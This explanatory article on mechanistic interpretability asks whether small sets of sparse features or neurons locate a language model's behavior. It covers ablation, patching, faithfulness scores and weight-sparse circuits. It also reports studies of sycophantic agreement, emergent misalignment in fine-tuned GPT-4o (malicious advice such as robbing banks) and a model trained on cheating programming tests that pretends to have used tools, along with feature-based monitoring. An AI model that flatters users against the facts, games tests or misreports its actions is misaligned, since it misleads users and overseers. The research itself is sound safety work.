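# Whether a few sparse features can fully locate a language model's behavior

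## Features, reconstructions and ablations

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it. Researchers in this field often attribute a behavior of a language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, to a handful of its many thousands of internal parts. To support such a claim, they disable all the other parts and show that the behavior remains. There is disagreement about what this result establishes. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to monitor those few parts for signs of dishonesty, or to delete them to remove an unwanted behavior, because both plans fail if other parts can also produce the behavior.

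Suppose a user tells a language model that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees, although it gives the right answer when nobody has offered an opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy. A team finds ten features (learned directions inside the model), disables all the others, and sees the model agree with the user just as before. The team concludes that it has found where the sycophancy happens.

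The ten features are invented, but the same difficulty occurs in real models. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied this kind of agreement in twelve open-weight models and traced it to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another. Those heads were enough to restore the behavior in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Replacing their outputs with averages disrupted the behavior in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, but not in a 70-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the heads were therefore sufficient for the behavior but not necessary, so whether Pandey "located" it there depends on whether locating a behavior requires both.

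### From activations to features

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that each output one number. The attention heads and the MLP add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model's activations are the values of all these parts for a particular input. They change with the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed.

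Interpreting neurons one at a time is difficult because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A toy model in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work. A single number h records two facts about a text, such as whether it is in French and whether it mentions a dog. It is defined as h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. A value of 1 then means French, −1 means a dog, and 0 means neither. The code fails only when both facts hold, because they cancel out and h is again 0. If each fact holds independently in one text out of a hundred, this happens in one text out of ten thousand, a small error rate for storing two features in the space of one. But someone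 who inspected h alone would see it respond to both French and dogs, and would struggle to name it.

The case against neurons has weakened recently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the inputs that most activate a neuron are about as coherent as those that most activate a learned feature. Unrelated meanings appear only across the neuron's full range of activity.

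The standard remedy for superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the rewriting is

x = x̂ + ε(x), where x̂ = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a fixed vector of length one, and fᵢ(x) measures how active that feature is on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. The vector b is a constant offset, n is the size of the dictionary, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features and offset do not reproduce. Marks and colleagues worked on Pythia-70M, a small model whose activation vectors have 512 entries, and made each dictionary 64 times as wide,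 for 32,768 features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) train an SAE to find directions by minimizing the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a constant α times the total activity of the features. Raising α gives sparser descriptions but less accurate copies. Neither term measures whether the model's later layers use the directions the SAE finds, so researchers have to test separately whether a feature matters to a behavior.

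The equation holds exactly for every input, but only because ε(x) contains whatever the other terms leave out. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. An explanation can drop the error or keep it as an "error node", a component that influences the output but has no interpretation.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP. An SAE takes in an activation and reconstructs it, while a transcoder takes in the MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output. This makes it easier to follow influence from layer to layer. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another in a later layer is a product of two numbers: how active the earlier feature is on this prompt, and a fixed quantity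 that researchers can compute from the transcoders' weights. With SAEs, the same path runs through the MLP's own nonlinear units, and both numbers change with the input. However, because the fixed quantity comes from the transcoders, it describes the model only as far as they approximate the MLPs accurately.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A list of features becomes an explanation of a behavior when the features form a circuit. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, with the connections among them, that someone proposes as the behavior's cause. In an early and much-studied example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Marks and colleagues later built circuits from SAE features instead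 of attention heads.

To isolate what a circuit does, researchers disable the rest of the model, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on a component's usual output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Wang and colleagues used a reference set of sentences with three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar but lost the information about which name occurs twice. Resample ablation inserts the component's value from a single other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for this method, which is that zeros and averages can both push a model into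 states that no real input would produce.

These choices affect the result. If every prompt in the reference set for the Sydney case has a user asserting something false, the average activation still carries the information that the user has made a false claim, and mean ablation leaves it in place. The circuit will then look smaller than it is, because the average activations supply some of the information it would otherwise have to compute.

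Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way. For sycophancy, the clean prompt might have the user assert that Australia's capital is Sydney and ask whether that is right, while the corrupted prompt attributes the same claim to a quiz-show contestant, so that the model says no. The experimenter saves the activations from the clean run, then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from "no" towards "yes". The experimenter can also put corrupted values into the clean run, which amounts to resample ablation.

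Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the original values were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, as two toy circuits show. If either of two features is enough to trigger agreement (an OR gate), restoring one brings the agreement back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still triggers it. If agreement needs both features (an AND gate), corrupting one destroys it, but restoring one has no effect. An experimenter who patches single features in only one direction will therefore miss the features in one of these two kinds of circuit.

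Patching also detects only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds the parts that deal with which leader it is, but misses the parts that make the answer a country. In the Sydney pair, it would find parts that distinguish whose opinion is at stake, but miss parts that function the same way for both prompts, such as those that recognize a question about capitals, however much the behavior depends on them.

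### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

To turn "the behavior survives" into a number, researchers pick a measure m of the behavior. The usual choice is a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and for the Sydney case m could be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", averaged over many prompts. Marks and colleagues then define

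faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) takes away credit for whatever lean towards "yes" remains when the model has no information about the particular prompt. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond that lean, and 1 means that it matches the full model on m. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted the same ratio for a shared benchmark of interpretability methods.

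Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the ten features alone 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and the team would report that the ten features recover 80% of the behavior. That percentage is based on logits. In odds, the full model favors "yes" by about 55 to 1 and the ten features alone by about 27 to 1, so someone who measured odds would say the features recover about half.

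Circuit completeness is the same ratio for the circuit's complement, M∖C, which is the model with the circuit ablated and all else left running:

circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is an awkward name for this score because lower is better. If the circuit contains everything that drives the behavior, removing it should leave none of the behavior, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

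The two ratios need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a whole. If ablating the ten features lowers the score from 4.0 to 0.85, completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1, and the team has a good case. If the score falls only to 3.3, completeness is 0.8. The ten features alone and the rest of the model without them then each reproduce 80% of the behavior. Faithfulness is the same in both situations. A high completeness value is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes contribute more once the circuit is removed (self-repair), and they may have contributed almost nothing in the intact model.

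### Three meanings of "located"

The claim that sycophancy happens in ten features can mean that those features are sufficient for it, that they are necessary for it, or that no other set would do as well. Faithfulness bears on sufficiency, and ablating the features bears on necessity. Testing the third meaning requires a search for other sets that do as well, which neither ratio provides.

Sufficiency is the weakest of the three. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. They rank "functional substitution", in which a reconstruction preserves the model's behavior, below an account that correctly predicts new interventions, because a substitute can give the right outputs through a different mechanism. Sufficiency and necessity also diverged in Pandey's largest models and in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), where eight directions reproduced most of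 the shift towards two of three kinds of sycophancy, but removing them changed little.

Necessity tests have the opposite weakness, because they can pick out components that many other behaviors also need. For example, disabling whatever lets a model parse English would also end its sycophancy. Careful studies therefore test for both necessity and sufficiency. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models match verbs to their subjects, scores the two separately and counts a component as necessary if mean ablation reduces the model's preference for the correct verb to nearly zero.

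Some small sets pass both tests. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept the six, along with four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same six layers, the divergence was 0.053. They also confirmed that zeroing the layers without sparing the six ruins the prediction. Otherwise the layers might not matter, and any six neurons would have looked sufficient.

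This result is among the cleanest of its kind, but its scope is narrow. The attention heads and all the other layers kept running, so the six neurons account for what six MLP blocks contribute, not for the whole behavior. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, so only the group as a whole is necessary. Across a broad sample of text, the neuron groups the method found explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts.

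Even a set that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. All of these test a single candidate. If ablation really destroys the behavior, an alternative set with no parts in common is unlikely, but one that shares some parts remains possible. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not even claim to have found the smallest sufficient set, let alone the only one.

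A rival set can also come from dividing the model into different units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had explained with SAE features. They found that about 200 plain MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reach near-perfect scores on both ratios, and that the neuron circuits are as sparse and faithful as those made of features. The two kinds of circuit may partly describe the same computation even with no entry in common, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features that closely match a single neuron make up 58 to 83% of feature activations in the late layers of Gemma models. To claim that no other set would do as well, researchers first have to decide when two sets count as different.

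## The view that a small sufficient set of features locates the behavior

Researchers who treat a small sufficient set as the location of a behavior have an argument against the worry about rival sets. Suppose the ten features from the Sydney example reproduce the agreement on their own, and the agreement disappears when someone removes them. If the ten depended on any component outside the set, ablating that component would have lowered faithfulness. If an outside component could produce the agreement without the ten, circuit completeness would have stayed high. Neither happened, so no outside component adds anything that the ten do not already supply. If a person can also read the ten features ("the user has stated an opinion", "the opinion is wrong", "agree"), then nothing important is left to find, and a rival set is probably the same mechanism described in other units.

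This argument holds only if the set has faithfulness near 1 and completeness near 0, and somebody has read and understood it. The best-known results often meet only two of these conditions.

### The hope of a complete list

The view grew out of a larger ambition called enumerative safety, which Cunningham and colleagues described as a dream of the field at the end of their 2023 paper on SAEs. The aim is to list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of that list, and so guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why a list might help. A claim like "a model will never lie" covers every possible input, while ordinary testing measures average performance on a sample. Nobody can try every input, but researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one. Olah called this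 a "vague, highly speculative idea".

Such a list is of little use unless people can tell which features drive which behavior, and that is practical only if each behavior depends on a few of them. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They ran Pythia-410M on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and at a single layer they replaced a few features at a time with their values from a sentence with a different name. Moving the model's predictions to the new name took fewer replacements with SAE features than with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). But the sparser dictionaries never got as close to the target predictions, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. In Pythia-70M, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25 to 40, which shows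 that the list of features was missing a good deal.

Longer lists of features may not solve the problem. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay expressing the personal views of an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that represents colored shapes with three features for color and three for shape. An SAE with enough capacity could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, and the longer list would no longer show the rule for combining colors and shapes. The essay also points out that a model might move a chess knight correctly without any feature that represents the rule, because the knowledge could be spread over many small circuits and heuristics. A list of features would then omit the rule. These objections apply to complete lists of features. They leave open the narrower claim that a few features can locate one particular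 behavior, which is mostly what experimenters have tested.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues ran the most influential of these tests in 2024. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Because each activation equals its SAE reconstruction plus an error term, they could redraw the model as a graph whose nodes are features and error terms at particular token positions, without changing what the model computes.

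They then estimated how much each node matters. Take the clean input "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The indirect effect (IE) of a node a is

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

A large positive value means that changing this one node moves the model a long way from "is" towards "are".

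Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for each node, and the graph has far too many nodes for that. Marks and colleagues therefore considered two approximations. Attribution patching uses only the slope of m at the node's clean value:

IE(a) ≈ (slope of m at the clean value of a) × (patch value of a − clean value of a)

Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the slopes for all nodes together, are enough to estimate every effect. The estimates are poor when m does not change linearly with a node's value. Suppose a node goes from 1 on the clean input to 0 on the patch input, and m stays at 4 until the node falls to 0.5, then declines steadily to 1. The true effect is −3, but the slope at the clean value is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated the effects of nodes in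 the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between the two values. In the example above, five of those points have a slope of 6 and five have a slope of 0. The average slope is 3, and multiplying it by the node's change of −1 gives the correct effect of −3.

The circuit consists of every node whose average estimated effect across examples, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold in size. Connections between nodes must pass a similar threshold. Lowering the threshold gives a larger circuit, so the researchers could plot faithfulness against size.

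They did this for four kinds of subject-verb agreement. In the simplest, the model continues "The parents" with a plural verb. In the second, the subject is inside a relative clause, so "The athlete that the managers" needs "like". In the other two, words separate the subject from its verb. "The athlete that the managers like" has a relative clause in between and needs "does", while "The secretaries near the cars" has a prepositional phrase in between and needs "have".

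Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on sentences held back for testing. When Marks and colleagues applied the same procedure to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half. Crowdworkers found the features easier to interpret than the neurons, and the features in the circuits easier to interpret than random features. However, the researchers scored the circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because components in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words, which might not appear in the test sentences.

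The strongest evidence for this view came from testing whether the features were necessary. Ablating only a few features eliminated the model's performance even with all the error nodes left in place, so the error nodes could not sustain correct agreement without those features. Achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

The features also worked poorly without the error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach, though removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Features and errors thus behaved somewhat like the two inputs of an AND gate. The error nodes also complicate the comparison of 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons, because a neuron is a single number and an error node is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that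 this made the comparison unfair.

Another gap separates the circuits that scored well from the circuit that people read. To show how the model handles agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to annotate by hand. The resulting account is plausible and fairly detailed. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit overlaps heavily with the one for prepositional phrases, which suggests a shared mechanism. But its faithfulness is 0.21, so it leaves about four fifths of the behavior unexplained. The result for circuits of fewer than 100 nodes is an average over four tasks, and this task may be harder than the others. Even so, the scores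 of larger circuits don't apply to the annotated circuit, however convincing it seems.

Marks and colleagues also ran the method on thousands of behaviors that they found automatically, by clustering contexts in which the model uses its internal parts in similar ways. Some clusters that looked like one mechanism turned out to contain several. In one cluster, the model continues a sequence with the next item, such as "4" after "3", and it relied both on general features for succession and on several narrow ones that respond to patterns like "A3 … A". The question of where a behavior happens can therefore have more than one answer, even if everyone accepts the tests.

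### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

Faithfulness is one way to test an explanation. Another is to use the features it identifies to change the behavior, which should work predictably if those features are really behind it. Marks and colleagues tried this with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels could not show whether the classifier had learned to detect profession or gender. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers, inspected each feature by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women or men. The researchers set those 55 features to zero and tested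 the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
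| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Agreement with gender fell almost to the 50% expected by chance, and the retrained classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them using the balanced data, which they had not used to choose the features. As a check, they then used the balanced data to pick the 55 features with the most influence on gender. Accuracy on profession was the same, but accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

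This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score. The people who selected the features had no examples that separated gender from profession, so they had to rely on their interpretation of the features, and a wrong interpretation would probably have shown up in the results. But the experiment provides limited evidence about location. The gender column measures how closely the classifier's answers follow gender, and it could drop to 50% while the model still represented gender in many other places. The edit was also broad, removing more than four fifths of the circuit.

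### Models with few connections

Error nodes arise because researchers use a second network to describe the first. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided them by training small language models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. The units of a circuit are the model's own neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, so no second network is needed to reconstruct the model's activations.

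Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find a circuit, they gave every unit an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few units on as possible. A unit that is switched off stays fixed at its average value over the whole training distribution. This is stricter than the mean ablation Marks and colleagues used, which averaged over sentences from the task itself and so can leave information about the task in place. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% on the right continuation. They then ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model running.

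The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well. Ablating them severely damaged performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

One of these circuits, with 12 units and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find where the string began, and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit meets all the conditions of the argument for location, because it reproduces the behavior, removing it badly impairs the behavior, and people can follow every step.

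Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. More text dilutes the average, so a sufficiently long nested list should make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in both the pruned circuit and the full model, and found that long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A circuit that merely imitated the model's outputs on the original task would probably not have revealed this weakness.

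Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and on harder tasks some units in the circuits also serve other functions. They also report that the circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. Under that test, the behavior should persist when any two values of a unit that the explanation treats as equivalent are swapped. It should also persist when any supposedly irrelevant unit is set to any value it takes in ordinary use, rather than only to its average, as in mean ablation. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

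The 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication of the main results, along with evidence that the circuits do not match what the full model computes. Pruning achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task, and some units played different roles in the pruned model than in the full one. This is a serious problem for the claim that the circuits locate the behavior. Because the switches are trained, the search may assemble a circuit that can do the task out of parts that the full model uses for something else. Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit in the full model, which guards against this to some extent but does not confirm the role that the explanation assigns to each part.

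One possible response is to study units outside a single task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that the dominant methods study components only on the inputs that belong to one behavior. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another presentation of this work, explains that a component can have different functions on different inputs. The project therefore tests whether people can understand individual weights across the full training distribution.

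The result extends beyond Python. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a natural-language model in which one small circuit predicts "eat" when a hungry character goes looking for something. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs like "spin" more likely. Of 15 further circuits, 14 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. But the procedure adds neurons until faithfulness and completeness are good enough, so the high scores partly reflect the stopping rule. The hunger-neuron experiment is more informative because it tests whether the neuron represents hunger.

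None of this applies directly to the dense models that people use. To begin addressing this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem that dense models lack ready-made interpretable units and that training sparse substitutes takes a lot of compute.

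### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that the neurons of a dense model already form small circuits, which would make sparse training and SAEs less important. In their view, earlier researchers missed this because they looked at the wrong values. In their comparison, Marks and colleagues had used the outputs of each MLP, after its final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that mixing. With the same scoring method, this made the circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

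Their explanation is that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons but not with individual entries of the mixed output. If this is right, the figure of 1,500 neurons came largely from a poor choice of unit. The two papers' results are not directly comparable, since Arora and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a far larger model than Pythia-70M. But they also tested SAE features in the larger model, and by the same scoring method the neuron circuits were only somewhat less sparse than the SAE feature circuits.

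To close the remaining gap, the researchers scored neurons with a different method, RelP. It replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for the particular input, and calculates slopes through those. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten, and it produced the near-perfect circuits of about 200 neurons. The approximations affect only which neurons enter the circuit, and the researchers measured the circuits' scores on the original model.

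A neuron circuit has no error nodes, and in this case it passes both ablation tests, but its size makes it hard to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge as a limitation that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Arora and colleagues used their method to study how a model answers a two-step question. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method returned a circuit of 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study of a different model, using transcoder features, had arrived at the same six categories. The researchers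 then strengthened or weakened each group, and five of the six changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For instance, when they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 questions of this type, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

Neurons and transcoder features may agree because many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two in October 2026, using 13 transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They matched each transcoder feature to the neuron with the most similar input and output directions. They called a feature a neuron feature if both similarities were above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the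 circuits for every transcoder but one. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the neuron features involved in addition reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

This overlap helps the view in one respect, because it would be harder to explain if each method were inventing its own structure.

The rest of the transcoder features are harder to regard as places in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, on one layer of a Gemma model. Even with about a million features in each, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of these were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while all the other features together scored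 about 0.05. A circuit made from these other features could be sufficient for a behavior, but a second training run could still yield a different set.

Some of the extra features that transcoders find are useful because they pick out things that single neurons do not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. They are unsure how far the original model represents these extra features. In the Gemma and Qwen models where they tracked neuron features layer by layer, such features were rare in the first half of the model, so the evidence that features and neurons share a location comes mostly from the later layers.

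## The view that a few features control a behavior without locating it

A feature that a second training run would not reproduce is unlikely to be where a behavior is located in the model, but it may still be useful. Suppose raising the feature makes a model lie and lowering it makes the model stop. An engineer can then monitor the feature during training, or lower it in a finished model, without knowing what else contributes to the lies. Similarly, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room although the heat comes from a boiler somewhere else. People who take this view require only that a feature reliably predict or change the behavior, not that it be sufficient or necessary for it.

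The usual test is steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the residual-stream activation at some layer, d is the feature's direction, and α is the steering strength, which is negative when pushing the model away from the feature. Steering leaves the rest of the model running, so success does not show that the feature could produce the behavior alone. Negative steering also differs from ablation because it subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the feature is inactive, so it can change the model more than removing the feature would.

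### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

The main evidence for this view comes from work on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after additional training (fine-tuning) on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the original GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested freelancing and selling valuables. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

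Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and mathematics. They gave each model 44 open-ended prompts and had another model count the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The rate of such answers was 0% for the original GPT-4o, between 56 and 71% for models fine-tuned on incorrect advice about mathematics, science, health or cars, and 20% for one fine-tuned on insecure code.

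To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on a middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by the increase. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. For the 40 with the strongest effect, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the best ten.

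The most effective feature was tenth in the ranking by activity. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play such a character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards it raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57%. A feature for sarcastic advice reached 43%, and the weakest of the ten reached 6%. Steering the misaligned models in the other direction made them behave better. OpenAI reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

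Another experiment suggests that the feature is more than a by-product of fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona, its prediction error fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the correct ones, so training on bad advice directly favors activating this feature. But steering with the feature doesn't reproduce all the effects of training. It led to illegal recommendations in 54% of cases on a separate test, compared with about 95% for models trained on obviously bad advice. It also didn't make the model more factually incorrect, although steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did.

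The toxic persona worked better as a warning sign. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. In mixtures of good and bad training data, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above 0% only when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

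A feature can even be a warning sign of a behavior that it does not cause. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it pretended more often to have used tools that it could not access, and the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. Steering with that feature did not increase the pretense, but steering with a different feature, related to deception, did. The toxic persona feature's activity was therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but it would have misled someone trying to locate the pretense.

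The toxic persona feature is an imperfect warning of misalignment. Fine-tuning on text written by people sometimes produced models that gave answers the grader called misaligned, even though the feature was not very active in them. These answers came mostly from models that had also become incoherent, and the researchers think this was probably a different phenomenon. The feature can also remain active after misalignment has nearly gone. Retraining the insecure-code model on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the feature's activation did not return to its original level.

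### What the first search missed

The search's results suggest a weakness, since the best feature ranked only tenth and another of the ten best ranked 573rd. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing pointed out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features whose activity changes most need not cause the behavior. Steering takes too much compute to try on every feature, so a causal feature that ranks too low is never tested. The search also needs two closely related models, one with the behavior and one without.

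Their alternative, latent attribution, estimates how much a feature contributed to an answer that the model actually gave:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

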